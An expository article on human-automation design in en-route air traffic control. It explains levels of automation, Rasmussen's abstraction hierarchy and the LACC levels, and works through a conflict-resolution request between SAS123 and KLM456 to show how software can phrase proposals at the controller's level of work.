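# Presenting Automation's Proposals at the Operator's Level of Work

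## Air traffic controllers and the automation that advises them

Level alignment is a design principle for automation that proposes a course of action but needs a decision from the operator, the person in charge of the process. The software can describe the same proposal as a movement (turn this aircraft right) or as a choice (a shorter route for this flight that gives up a margin the rules normally require). Under level alignment, the description should match the kind of thinking the operator is already doing, so that the software does the translating instead of the operator. The Reduced Autonomy Workspace, a design approach from 2022, applied this principle to air traffic control.

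### What a controller does

An en-route controller looks after aircraft between airports, mostly during the climb, cruise or early descent. The first duty is separation, which means keeping any two aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) apart vertically. An airliner may therefore pass directly over another if they are 1,000 feet apart. A conflict arises when two flights are on course to break both limits at once. The controller resolves it with a clearance, an instruction or permission to the pilot to take a new heading, altitude or route. Speed changes are rarer at high altitude, where an airliner's slowest and fastest usable speeds are close together, according to *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025). This doctoral thesis from Delft is based largely on experiments with professional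 controllers.

Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors, blocks of airspace that often have a floor and a ceiling as well as sides. A flight passes from the airport tower to approach control, then to area control and perhaps upper area control. Each time it leaves a sector, the controller transfers it to the next one and the pilot switches to that sector's radio frequency. Two controllers normally staff an en-route sector. The executive controller talks to the pilots and has final authority, while the coordinating controller deals with the neighbouring sectors and keeps the executive's workload manageable.

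The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, run by the intergovernmental organisation EUROCONTROL, covers the airspace above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. It handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025, with an average of 5,600 a day from June to September (EUROCONTROL, 2026). De Rooij simulated two Maastricht sectors as a single unit, in which a controller would ordinarily handle 20 to 25 flights at a time.

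Sector boundaries create extra work because an aircraft that is safe in one sector may be heading for trouble just inside the next, where a different controller has plans the first cannot see. Neighbouring centres therefore sign letters of agreement, which specify where and at what altitudes flights cross and may add separation criteria beyond the basic minimum. Controllers need to talk to each other much less with these letters in place, but the letters also rule out some efficient routes. A controller who wants an exception has to ask the colleague responsible for the other side, who may be at the next desk or on a direct telephone line.

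Almost every clearance that keeps aircraft apart makes a flight less efficient. A turn adds distance, and a change of altitude may take an aircraft away from the height at which it burns least fuel. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) described commercial carriers with profit margins so thin that short delays caused large losses, and a "zero accident" philosophy at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. When safety and efficiency directly conflict, safety takes priority. More often, a controller has several safe solutions and must judge how much efficiency to give up for extra safety margin. A good proposal from a machine has to help with that judgement.

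### From detecting conflicts to proposing solutions

Controllers already have software that detects conflicts. Short-term conflict alert projects each aircraft's path in a straight line from its present position, heading and speed, and gives about two minutes' warning of a loss of separation. Medium-term conflict detection looks up to 20 minutes ahead and predicts each trajectory from the flight plan. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 15 nautical miles in two minutes and 150 in twenty. The longer forecast leaves time for a gentle correction, but wind or a change of plan can make it wrong in that time, so the controller has to judge which early warnings deserve action.

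Neither tool tells the controller what to do about a conflict. Maastricht has moved partway toward giving such advice. A controller there can ask for the predicted minimum distance between any two flights, and the menus for entering a clearance highlight the unsafe options. In 2024 the centre added the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display. According to de Rooij, it shows which combinations of heading and altitude are free of conflicts for the next eight minutes, and the controller still chooses among them.

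The next step is a resolution proposal. The software searches the safe options, ranks them and proposes one to the controller, specifying the aircraft, the turn and the time by which to make it. Researchers have published algorithms for this for more than two decades, but de Rooij reports that none was in operational service when he wrote. Nobody has been able to prove that the solutions are always safe, which makes certification hard, and the law leaves the executive controller responsible for the outcome. In surveys that de Rooij cites, controllers favored automation as long as it supported their decisions and did not take them over.

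### Levels of automation

Engineers usually describe such steps with a scale of levels of automation, which ranks systems by how much of a task the machine does instead of the human. Sheridan and Verplank drew up the best-known scale in 1978, with ten levels for remotely operated robots. The National Research Council's version for air traffic control runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. In the middle of the scale, at level 4, the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

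European planners use a shorter scale from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that coordinates the modernisation of European air traffic management. The scale appears in the 2025 edition of the European master plan. The table combines de Rooij's account of the levels with the names of the human roles from SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*.

| Level | What the automation does | What the human does |
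|---|---|---|
| 0, low automation | Gathers, exchanges and analyses data | Takes all the decisions |
| 1, decision support | Shows the feasible options | Chooses and acts ("enhanced decision-maker") |
| 2, resolution support | Proposes the best option and carries out what the human decides | Accepts the proposal or improves on it ("director") |
| 3, conditional automation | Chooses and acts | Oversees and overrides ("supervisor") |
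| 4, confined automation | Decides and acts alone within a predefined scope, and requests supervision outside it | Steps in when needed ("safeguarder") |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a separate scale for artificial intelligence, which it described in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Level 0 covers the automated gathering and analysis of information with no link to decisions. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, including with decisions. At Level 2, the person and the AI cooperate, and the AI takes some decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, people intervene little or not at all in real time.

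Some of the researchers whom de Rooij cites object that the levels in these scales are only categories, and that a system need not pass through them in order or reach the top, although the numbering suggests it should. The National Research Council had already cautioned that its own scales were relative and qualitative. It also wanted to limit the level of automation at which a computer selects an action, with a lower limit when the consequences are more uncertain and risky. By that test, handing an aircraft over to the next controller is a good candidate for high automation, while sending a pilot a new instruction is a poorer one, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may get it wrong.

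### Where automation stands in 2026

European air traffic control is still near the bottom of its own automation scale. SESAR JU expects operations to be at level 0 in 2030, with some machine learning in support, at level 2 by 2035, and at level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045. If the plan holds, resolution proposals will become a normal part of the job in the first half of the 2030s. However, SESAR JU runs the programme and set these targets itself, and aviation has a long record of missing such targets. Forecasts of highly automated control were already in print in 1987.

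The rules are also unfinished. EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second notice, planned for 2026, would extend that general framework to the rules for each aviation domain. In June 2026 the agency released draft technical guidance that explores Level 3 for the first time. The draft (EASA, 2026) describes operations at that level in which the human may be working remotely or not present at all. EASA took comments on it until 12 August.

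ARGOS, at Maastricht, is the most concrete European project of this kind. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that would display conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out by itself. According to De Rooij, the centre plans a first mode in which ARGOS suggests a plan for every flight and the controller approves it, rejects it or asks for a revision. Later modes would give the software full control of simple flights and eventually of all flights, with an alert to the controller when a flight falls outside what it can handle. In May 2026 EUROCONTROL (2026) was still looking for a programmer for the project's human-machine interface, so the part controllers will see is evidently not finished.

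The newest American system, SMART, advises the traffic managers who look after the airspace as a whole, not the controllers who separate the aircraft. The FAA launched the $875 million software tool on 21 September 2026, with a rollout that starts at three airports around Washington. WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) describes it as a way to reduce congestion by adjusting flight schedules in advance, based on the weather, the wind and all the other planned flights. Phillip Buckendorf, who heads the company behind the software, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the tool only recommends and that a human always decides. SMART will not propose a turn to a controller, but a traffic manager has to accept or refuse its recommendations.

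### The ironies of automation

SESAR's level 4 and the later modes of ARGOS both rely on a person to step in when the software reaches its limits. This has been a known weak point since 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which tends to be the hard part. The operator also gets less practice and spends more time monitoring, which people do badly. The operator must then take over the hardest problems with little warning, without having been involved and with faded skills. De Rooij considers these problems largely unresolved. For example, when traffic collapsed during the pandemic, controllers reported that their skills were eroding, and they needed extra simulator hours to stay ready for heavy traffic.

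A handover can make matters worse if it comes late and consists of raw detail, such as two callsigns, a heading and a countdown. The controller then has to spend the available seconds finding both aircraft on the screen, projecting their paths in space and time, and working out why the software proposes the turn and what reasons there might be against it, all while keeping this information in mind to make a decision. These tasks closely match the National Research Council's list of controllers' weak points, which include detecting rare and unexpected events, extrapolating complex trajectories in four dimensions, and using working memory to solve complicated problems. According to the same account, controllers are good at solving problems that need creativity or broader knowledge, provided that they have accurate information that stays in view.

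Proposals that arrive in good time have a milder version of the same problem. De Rooij warns that checking whether a machine's solution is feasible may take a controller as much analysis as devising one, and sometimes more. The promised saving in workload then disappears, even if the proposal was good.

Levels of automation offer little help with this, because they specify who does each task but not the terms in which the controller and the software communicate. At SESAR's level 2, the screen might show "turn right ten degrees" or "shorter route available if the neighbouring sector accepts a smaller margin". Both messages belong at that level, since the software has done the same calculation and the controller has the same power to refuse. But the first leaves the controller to discover that there is a trade-off, which the second states.

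Official guidance touches on how software should phrase a proposal that needs a controller's decision, but does not settle it. EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that the level of explanation should suit the operational context, but its conference paper does not specify which level suits a controller in the middle of a shift. The National Research Council came closer in 1998, when it counted converting raw data into a form better suited to the user's needs as a mark of more advanced automation. Its examples were single quantities, such as the time until two aircraft meet or a priority score based on that time, whereas a proposal has to convey what the software would do, what that would achieve and which rule prevents it.

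## What a level of abstraction is

An air traffic controller can describe the same aircraft by its position on the radar screen, its route, or the time it needs to reach its destination. Each description is correct, and each suits a different decision. A level of abstraction is the kind of description someone uses to handle a situation. The idea came to air traffic control from industrial control rooms, where operators had to make sense of many separate readings.

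### Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy

Jens Rasmussen worked on the control of process plants at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. In *Coping with complexity*, Rasmussen and Lind (1981) proposed using a computer to combine a plant's measurements into information at several levels of abstraction, to help operators during disturbances. In *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management*, Rasmussen (1985) described a decision-maker's knowledge of a complex system as a hierarchy of functions, called the abstraction hierarchy, with physical objects at the bottom and purposes at the top.

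Each item in the hierarchy serves an end one level up and is achieved by means one level down. Controllers keep aircraft separated for safety, which is one level above separation. They separate aircraft using flight plans, one level below, and a flight plan in turn needs waypoints that the aircraft can reach at a speed it can fly. An end can usually be achieved in several ways, since either a turn or a change of altitude can separate the same two aircraft. A means can also affect more than one end. For example, the turn that restores separation also burns fuel.

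In *Solution Space Concept for Trajectory-Based Air Traffic Control*, Klomp (2023) drew up such a hierarchy for a future kind of en-route control in which every aircraft follows a planned path through space and time. Klomp took the five levels from Rasmussen and supplied the examples.

| Level | Question | In en-route control |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What is the system for? | Safety, efficiency, productivity |
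| Abstract function | Which laws and priorities govern the work? | Separation, the movement of aircraft, economy |
| Generalised function | What upholds those laws and priorities? | A flight plan in space and time, aircraft performance, the volume that bounds movement |
| Physical function | What are the components, and what can they do? | Waypoints, the range of usable speeds, the sector, restricted areas, other traffic |
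| Physical form | What form do the components take? | The place and time of each waypoint, the minimum and maximum speed, the sector's size and shape |

In normal operation, a controller only needs to see that the goals at the top of the hierarchy are being met. When something goes wrong, such as a predicted loss of separation, the controller can follow the links down to the flight plan and waypoints to find a solution. The hierarchy covers what the work has to achieve and what limits it. Klomp made the hierarchy before deciding which parts of the work a human or a machine should do.

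### Skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour

Rasmussen also classified behaviour by how much reasoning it takes. Skill-based behaviour runs without deliberate thought, as when an experienced controller's hand moves to the right menu. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule or procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to reason from a mental model of how things work.

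Klomp gives examples of each way of solving a conflict. Controllers use rules when they let a slower aircraft pass behind a faster one, as they commonly do, or repeat a solution that worked in a similar case. If neither option is available, they have to devise a solution and test it against the overall goal, which takes the most thought.

These three kinds of behaviour classify how a person thinks, whereas the abstraction hierarchy classifies what the person is thinking about, so they do not correspond to its bottom, middle and top levels. A controller who grants every request for a shorter route on a quiet night is applying a rule to a question about goals. A controller who wonders why an aircraft has not begun its turn is reasoning from knowledge about a physical event. Klomp analysed the two separately, and the first experiment in the thesis illustrates why. Everyone had information at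 the same levels of abstraction, but novices often used the display to find a solution, while experts typically used it to check one they already had in mind.

The mix-up has some basis in Rasmussen's own theory, where knowledge-based reasoning relies on a mental picture of the system that can be at any level of abstraction. But designers of proposals need to distinguish the level of abstraction from the kind of reasoning, because a busy controller may approve a proposal out of habit even when the software presents it in terms of goals.

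### The six levels of LACC

Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden found Rasmussen's five levels insufficient when they set out to design traffic management for drones over cities (Lundberg, Arvola and colleagues, 2018, *Cognitive work analysis in the conceptual design of first-of-a-kind systems*). They had no existing traffic to study or operators to observe, and the system's purpose was partly undecided. They therefore added a level above functional purpose for the situation and how people frame it, for example as a problem of airspace design, regulation or who owns the air.

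In the following years, Lundberg and others proposed the Levels of Autonomy in Cognitive Control (LACC), which have the same six-step structure. The levels are part of the Joint Control Framework, a method for charting what humans and machines perceive, decide and do over time. The fullest definitions are in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (2021), which attaches questions to each level. *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) restates the levels for en-route control and includes a flight from Norway across Sweden to Poland. The flight begins on a detour and can take a direct route once a restricted area is no longer in the way. The table describes this flight at all six levels.

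| LACC level | Question | The flight from Norway to Poland |
|---|---|---|
| 6, frames | What kind of situation is this? | An overflight on a detour that may soon be unnecessary |
| 5, effects | What do we want to achieve? | Reach Poland safely and with less harm to the climate |
| 4, values | How well are we doing, what thresholds apply, and which goal gives way? | The distance saved by flying direct, with safety taking priority over the saving |
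| 3, generic | Which reusable plan fits? | Follow the detour, then go direct as soon as the way is clear |
| 2, implementation | How does the plan apply to this case and its limits? | A specific route and turning point, given the restricted area and the aircraft's turn radius |
| 1, physical | Where are things, and what state are they in? | The aircraft's position, altitude and speed at this moment |

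"Values" here refers to performance indicators, their thresholds and the trade-offs between them, and has little to do with moral convictions. The first five levels correspond roughly to Rasmussen's, from physical form up to functional purpose.

The definitions also vary from paper to paper. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, is an earlier draft of the approach that became the Reduced Autonomy Workspace. The draft and the 2021 paper call level 5 "effects", but the 2025 paper calls it "goals" and includes the aims of a single flight, such as reaching a certain place at a certain time. The draft's example of level 6 is maintaining safe and efficient traffic in a certain airspace at a certain time. Under the other two definitions, this would mostly count as a goal, because their level 6 frames are situations, such as two aircraft in conflict. At level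 3, the 2021 and 2025 papers emphasise plans that people can reuse, whereas the draft describes making plans and working out how to implement them, which comes close to level 2.

Lundberg and colleagues also give each level two meanings, one for the traffic and one for the controller's work. At level 3, for example, the traffic meaning covers a plan for a flight, while the work meaning covers a procedure for taking over an aircraft from another sector. An analyst who says something is "at level 3" should therefore specify which meaning they intend.

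People do not stay at one level for long. *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* describes a simulated planning task in which an operator had to prevent conflicts between two drone delivery services. Most of the work was at levels 2 and 3, where the operator placed and adjusted no-fly zones. But four times in 3 minutes and 23 seconds, the operator went from judging the whole situation to acting at the lower levels, inspected the result, and returned to the higher levels to judge again. An operator's level is therefore the one where they do most of their work, though they regularly move to the others.

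### Level of automation

LACC specifies what kind of thinking a task involves, whether a human or a machine does it. The word "autonomy" in its name makes it easy to confuse with a scale of automation, which describes how a task is divided between human and machine.

Nylin and colleagues word one proposal at two levels of abstraction, keeping the division of labour between software and operator the same. Two flights, SAS123 and KLM456, are on course to pass too close to each other. At level 3, the software prompts the operator to choose whether it should turn SAS123 left or right. At level 5, it requests permission to let SAS123 fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow, which would solve the conflict optimally, and reports that it has detected no conflicting traffic there.

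The first question offers two options, "left or right", and the other version offers only one, so a strict reader could rank them differently on a scale where suggesting a single course of action has its own level. Replacing the first question with "May I turn SAS123 right?" would remove this difference, and the controller would still have to find out what is wrong with a right turn.

The division of labour can also change while the level of abstraction stays the same. In 2025 Lundberg and colleagues worked with air traffic control experts on a digital assistant for the flight to Poland. The assistant would keep testing whether the direct route was clear of restricted areas, and the controller would then spend about 10 seconds checking it for conflicts with other aircraft. Both checks are at LACC level 2 because they test a specific route. The participants were willing to leave the first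 check to the software but wanted to do the second themselves. This may be because people are more cautious when the goal is safety than when it is efficiency, though the researchers say this explanation needs further study.

A complete description of a design needs both scales, because a single figure for the level of automation would not show how operators' control varies across levels of abstraction. In the drone system of *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, for example, operators do not steer individual drones at level 1, because nobody could steer every drone over a city and still have time to plan. They are mostly free to act at levels 2 and 3, while rules and regulations restrict them above that.

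Researchers disagree about how useful levels of automation are for designing cooperation. As Nylin and colleagues recount, Bradshaw and others criticised the idea that work can switch between human and machine without affecting the system as a whole. Kaber replied that the critics were confusing automation with autonomy. He also found the levels convenient for specifying who does what in which situation, which engineers must eventually do. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the levels predict workload badly in complex settings. Even if they do, Kaber's practical point seems right.

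### Detail, scale and time

A higher level of abstraction doesn't necessarily mean less detail. A proposal about goals could list the fuel, minutes and emissions saved for each of ten flights, while a physical description could contain only one callsign and one altitude. Software can therefore remove detail from a proposal and still leave it at the wrong level.

The controllers in the 2025 workshop had two different complaints about detail. One prototype assistant contacted them from another sector to coordinate a route close to their own, and they thought it showed too much because they weren't interested in traffic details there. A second prototype offered to take charge of a flight and resolve its conflicts, and the controllers told Lundberg and colleagues that it showed the wrong details. They already knew the traffic in their own sector. They wanted to know which parameters the assistant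 would consider and how it would react if another aircraft changed its route. A shorter message would not have helped them, and one at a higher level of abstraction might not have either, because their questions were more about the assistant than the traffic.

Abstraction is also distinct from aggregation, and Rasmussen and Lind treated them separately from the start. Aggregation means grouping parts into larger units, so a controller might consider one aircraft, a stream of arrivals or the whole sector. Each has a description at every level of abstraction. For example, the positions of all the aircraft in a sector are a physical description of a large unit, and one passenger flight's need to arrive by noon is a goal of a small one. Rasmussen combined the two distinctions in a grid after finding that people who diagnose faults move between functions and components as well as between the whole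 plant and its parts.

A longer time horizon also does not imply a higher level of abstraction. Klomp's thesis contains separate hierarchies for three stages of planning: 24 to 12 hours before a flight, from several hours to half an hour before, and the last 30 minutes. All three have safety at the top and terrain and weather further down, so even the plan for the next day includes quite concrete things. The stages differ in what they produce. The earliest produces a structure for the airspace, which becomes one of the means for planning individual flights in the next stage.

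In practice, people who work at a higher level also tend to look further ahead. The controller whom Nylin and colleagues imagine for a future system does so at a higher level than the software and over a longer period. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues (2006), in *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams*, found a similar split by role in teams that run partly automated systems. Managers worked at the levels of functional purpose and abstract function, and operational staff worked at physical function and physical form. A controller who separates aircraft by radio looks more like the operational staff. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that today's controllers work at level 5, like the goal-setting controller Nylin and colleagues imagine.

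### Hard cases

Some messages, such as "Turn left", seem to be at several levels at once. Lundberg and colleagues put the controller's words over the radio at level 1, because speaking is a physical act. The turn, as a constraint on one aircraft, is at level 2. Nylin and colleagues put the choice between left and right to solve a conflict at level 3.

We can identify levels of abstraction by separating means from ends, which wording alone doesn't do. Something is a means if it could be replaced without defeating the purpose. If a text message to the cockpit would work as well as the radio call, the call was only a means to the turn. If any heading that takes the aircraft behind the other one would work, that particular turn was only a means to the plan to pass behind. If a climb would also work, that plan was only a means to keeping the aircraft apart.

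The separation minimum of 5 nautical miles is harder to assign to a single level. It is a numerical threshold, and *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* puts thresholds at level 4. But it also limits where a particular route can go, which makes it a constraint at level 2. Nylin and colleagues give keeping aircraft a certain distance apart as an example of an effect goal at level 5, with distance as a proxy for safety. Klomp puts separation one step below safety, as a means to it.

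Klomp's placement makes more sense. Controllers observe the 5-mile minimum to keep the risk of collision low, but nothing changes abruptly when the distance between two aircraft drops from 5.1 miles to 4.9. The 2021 paper itself notes that performance indicators are incomplete, indirect measures of the goals behind them.

The choice of level also affects what the software can propose. If a program treats a margin as a fixed constraint at level 2, it will discard every route that breaks the margin without showing it to the controller. If it treats the margin as a value at level 4, it can evaluate whether some of the margin is worth giving up. Klomp distinguishes between physical and intentional constraints. An aircraft's maximum speed is a physical constraint, so no one can grant an exception to it. A separation requirement is intentional, meaning it comes from a rule. Controllers would not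 negotiate the minimum between two aircraft, but they do sometimes ask a colleague to accept a smaller margin at a sector boundary, as in the proposal for SAS123.

Workload is an odd case because it is not a property of the traffic. Lundberg and colleagues place the controller's workload at level 4, which fits if workload is an indicator that should stay below some limit and may compete with other aims. For example, software that can consult a controller has to balance a more efficient route against the risk of overloading the person who has to approve it. Lundberg and colleagues put the causes of workload lower down. Level 2 includes the limit on how many pilots and co-workers a controller can talk to at once, and the repeated route testing that the digital assistant would take over. The assistant would therefore do a level 2 task to improve a level 4 value. Workload is fairly easy to place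 on the scale as long as the analyst keeps the controller's work separate from the traffic.

### Whether two analysts would agree

Two analysts would probably agree that an aircraft's position is physical and that safety is a goal, but they would agree less often when choosing between neighbouring levels. In *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, the researchers first placed each event roughly, then reviewed and adjusted the placements later. Two of them framed the problem situations together, and they checked the scenarios with developers and controllers. *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* gives no figure for how often two people working separately chose the same level, and neither do Lundberg and colleagues for their 2025 workshop.

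Without such figures, the best clue is how consistently the Linköping researchers apply their own scale, and the results are mixed. The 2021 paper puts temporary geofences (virtual boundaries that drones may not cross) at level 3, landing zones that would work like geofences at level 2, and the physical aspects of geofenced areas at level 1. These placements can be reconciled, since a geofence is a reusable pattern that an operator fits to a particular site, which gives it a location. But another person coding the same discussion could easily have chosen different levels.

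The message about SAS123 raises the same doubt. Nylin and colleagues label it level 5, but they also write that it relates to the goals and trade-offs at levels 4 and 5, and they place the controller's decision about it at level 4. This discrepancy would matter to a designer who needed to tell goals from trade-offs exactly, but it matters less for choosing between the two versions of the proposal, because only one of them shows the controller what a right turn would gain and which rule it would break.

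## Turning a flight path into a choice between a goal and a rule

*Reduced autonomy workspace (RAW)* (Nylin, Johansson Westberg and Lundberg, 2022) uses the conflict between SAS123 and KLM456 as a worked example of how software can turn a flight path into a question about goals and rules, and then turn the controller's answer back into a flight path.

RAW is meant for highly autonomous software that works alongside a person and sometimes reaches the limit of what it may decide alone. In the handovers that Bainbridge worried about, the software gives up and the person takes over. In the SAS123 case the software keeps the task, consults the controller about one decision, and carries on. The approach is also supposed to work for larger handovers, in which the person takes over part of the work, but the example doesn't include one. It has four phases:

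1. The software identifies a need to consult the controller.
2. It evaluates whether to do so, and if so, when and how.
3. The controller takes in the request and responds.
4. The software carries out a solution based on the response.

Nylin and colleagues restrict the approach to non-critical situations, so that an unanswered request somewhat reduces efficiency but doesn't compromise safety. Alarms and backup systems still have to handle anything urgent.

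### Two ways out of the conflict

In the future system the researchers imagine, the software resolves conflicts and carries out plans, mostly at LACC levels 1 to 3. The controller sets goals, plans further ahead and coordinates with other people, mostly at levels 4 to 6. In one example, two aircraft, SAS123 and KLM456, are flying at the same high altitude on paths that cross at an acute angle, with SAS123 slightly behind.

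The software has already ruled out a change of speed or altitude because of factors such as wind and other traffic, which leaves two possible turns. A slight right turn is the most efficient solution, but it takes SAS123 closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. A left turn follows the rules but makes the flight longer.

The software could carry out the left turn without consulting anyone. It calculates that the right turn would probably cause no problem in the neighboring sector, but it has neither the authority nor the means to arrange the turn with that sector's controller. The controller using the software has both, and may also have information that the software lacks.

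Nylin and colleagues anticipate the objection that autonomous software should be able to settle such a small matter itself. They reply that nobody can define every case in advance, so some situations will always exceed the software's limits. That is true, but the main obstacle in this case is that the software lacks authority. Two neighbouring centres could agree beforehand to let it use part of the margin whenever the airspace just beyond the border is empty, and then it would not need to ask the controller. The example therefore works best as a stand-in for exceptions that nobody has agreed on yet.

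### Why the neighbour has to agree

SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques*, a page in an online aviation safety reference, gives the usual rule for sector borders. A controller must not direct an aircraft closer to the edge of the sector than half the separation minimum, unless local arrangements differ. With a minimum of 5 nautical miles, the margin is 2.5. If the controllers on both sides follow the rule, aircraft on opposite sides of the border stay at least 5 nautical miles apart without the controllers having to call each other.

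The software proposes to let SAS123 fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the border than this. The consequences are simple to calculate:

- SAS123 passes 2.5 − 1.7 = 0.8 miles from the border.
- Another aircraft may lawfully fly 2.5 miles beyond the border, so the two could be 0.8 + 2.5 = 3.3 miles apart.

At the same altitude, 3.3 miles is a loss of separation, even though the neighbouring controller has followed every rule. The 1.7-mile shortfall equals the size of the exception. If that controller made the same exception at the same place, the aircraft could come within 1.6 miles of each other.

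To restore the full 5 miles, the neighbouring controller would have to keep other traffic at that altitude at least 4.2 miles from the border while SAS123 passes. The right turn in effect takes up a strip of the neighbour's airspace 1.7 miles wide. An aircraft flying straight towards the border at 450 knots would cross that strip in about 14 seconds.

The request to the controller includes the clause "no conflicting traffic detected in Sector X", and the controller's decision depends heavily on it. For the clause to be useful, the software has to search at least 4.2 miles into the next sector for as long as SAS123 is inside the margin. Even a perfect search would cover only the current positions and planned paths of aircraft, and the controller next door may be about to turn one towards the border to solve a different conflict. The clause can help the first controller decide whether to call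 the second, but it can't replace the call. The first controller also has to take the search on trust, because the message gives no way of checking it.

Real margins vary from border to border. In *How close can you vector an aircraft to an airspace boundary?* (2020), a thread on the aviation forum PPRuNe, one contributor said that local margins range from 0 to 5 miles and that aircraft there regularly cross the line after some quick coordination. Another, writing about Greenland and Denmark, reported margins of zero, half or all of the separation minimum, depending on the type of boundary. Anonymous forum posts are weak evidence, but these are consistent with the UK CAA's *SERA.8010 Separation minima*, which requires neighbouring service providers to consult each other when they choose the minima for routes close to a shared boundary.

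This variation affects how a controller would read the request. If the margin is 2.5 miles, "1.7 NM closer than allowed" puts SAS123 0.8 miles from the border. If the margin is 5 miles, SAS123 stays 3.3 miles away, and if it is zero, SAS123 goes 1.7 miles into the next sector. A controller who knows the local margin can work out the distance, but the software has already calculated it and could include it in the request.

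### The two wordings, before and after revision

Nylin and colleagues rewrote the level 3 message between the draft and the published article, so the question about turning left or right appears only in the draft.

| | Draft | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | Mentions the conflict between the two aircraft, then: "should I turn SAS123 left or right?" | "I would like to turn SAS123 right by x degrees. Is that OK?" |
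| Level 5 | Requests permission for SAS123 to go 1.7 NM past the limit near Sector X, as the optimal solution to a conflict, and reports no conflicting traffic there | The same request, with the clauses in a different order |

The revision makes the comparison fairer in one way. Both published messages contain a single proposal for the controller to approve or refuse, so they are clearly at the same level of automation.

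In another way, the revision makes the comparison less fair. The draft's level 3 question includes both aircraft and the fact that they are in conflict. The published version leaves out KLM456 and the conflict, so a controller reading it would first have to discover that there was a problem.

Nylin and colleagues argue that the level 3 message would lead the controller to go down to level 1 or 2 to find the reasons for the turn, which takes time and may interrupt work at the higher levels. The message also doesn't indicate that the turn is the optimal solution, so the controller may wonder about alternatives.

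All of this is plausible, but some of the trouble comes from missing information, which would be a problem at any level of abstraction. Suppose the software sent this message (the angle is invented): "Turn SAS123 right by 6 degrees to avoid KLM456. It will pass 0.8 NM from Sector X. No conflicting traffic detected there." This still describes a movement, but it contains most of the facts in the level 5 request. The controller would have to remember that 0.8 NM breaks the rule and work out what the turn gains. The level 5 wording still has an advantage, but a smaller one than the published pair suggests. An experiment on level alignment would need to give both groups of controllers the same facts.

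### What a fuller request would contain

The level 5 request gives the size of the breach, 1.7 miles, but not the size of the saving. The only hint of a benefit is the word "optimally". To decide whether the saving justifies the breach, a controller has to guess the saving or measure the two routes on the screen, which is the work the message was supposed to remove.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the right turn adds 0.4 nautical miles to the flight and the left turn adds 2.4, so the right turn saves 2 miles. At 450 knots that is 16 seconds, or about 11 kilograms of fuel at a burn rate of 40 kilograms a minute. A busy controller could reasonably decide that this isn't worth a phone call. Now suppose a thunderstorm forces the left turn much wider, so that the right turn saves 12 miles. That is 96 seconds and 64 kilograms of fuel, and the call looks more worthwhile.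 The software would send the same request in both cases.

The request also leaves out what will happen if the controller refuses or doesn't reply. In this case SAS123 turns left, which is safe. A controller who doesn't know this might feel obliged to stop all other work and solve the conflict.

The closing question, "Is that OK?", combines two decisions. The controller decides whether the exception is worth asking for, and then the neighbour decides whether to grant it. In the published article, a positive reply means that the controller thought coordination was a good idea, and the software then turns the aircraft. But a controller might press "yes" to mean "I'll ask", and SAS123 would turn before the neighbour had agreed. A button labelled "Sector X agrees" would be safer.

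With the same invented saving of 2 miles and an invented deadline, a fuller request might read:

> SAS123 can avoid KLM456 by passing 0.8 NM from Sector X, 1.7 NM less than the required margin. This saves 2 NM (16 seconds, 11 kg of fuel) compared with a left turn. The system has detected no conflicting traffic in Sector X. Will you ask Sector X? Unless it agrees by 14:32, SAS123 will turn left.

This is nearly twice as long as the published request, which is a real drawback for someone with 20 other flights to look after. The software could leave out the seconds and the fuel, since they measure the same detour as the distance. The deadline and the saving in miles seem worth the extra words.

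The message would still not be enough for the phone call, because a description that suits one controller may be at the wrong level for the colleague who has to grant the exception. The controller next door would presumably want to know where along the border SAS123 will pass, at what altitude and when, so that they can find the place on their own screen. The first controller would have to look up these level 1 and 2 facts, or the software could display them to the neighbour once the call begins.

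### The case on a time chart

Nylin and colleagues analysed the case using the Joint Control Framework. *A framework for describing interaction between human operators* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) describes the method. The analyst decides which processes, people and machines to include, then examines the levels at which they interact, and finally charts the interactions over time.

The chart, called the Score, looks like sheet music. It has six parallel lines, one for each LACC level, and time runs from left to right. Dots on the lines mark where someone or something perceives information, makes a decision or takes an action. Each process has its own set of six lines, and the analyst can stack the sets to see what happens at the same time.

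The height of a dot depends on what the information or action represents, not on the physical control. Pulling a lever belongs on level 4 if it changes the balance between two goals, and on level 1 if it changes the speed of a vehicle.

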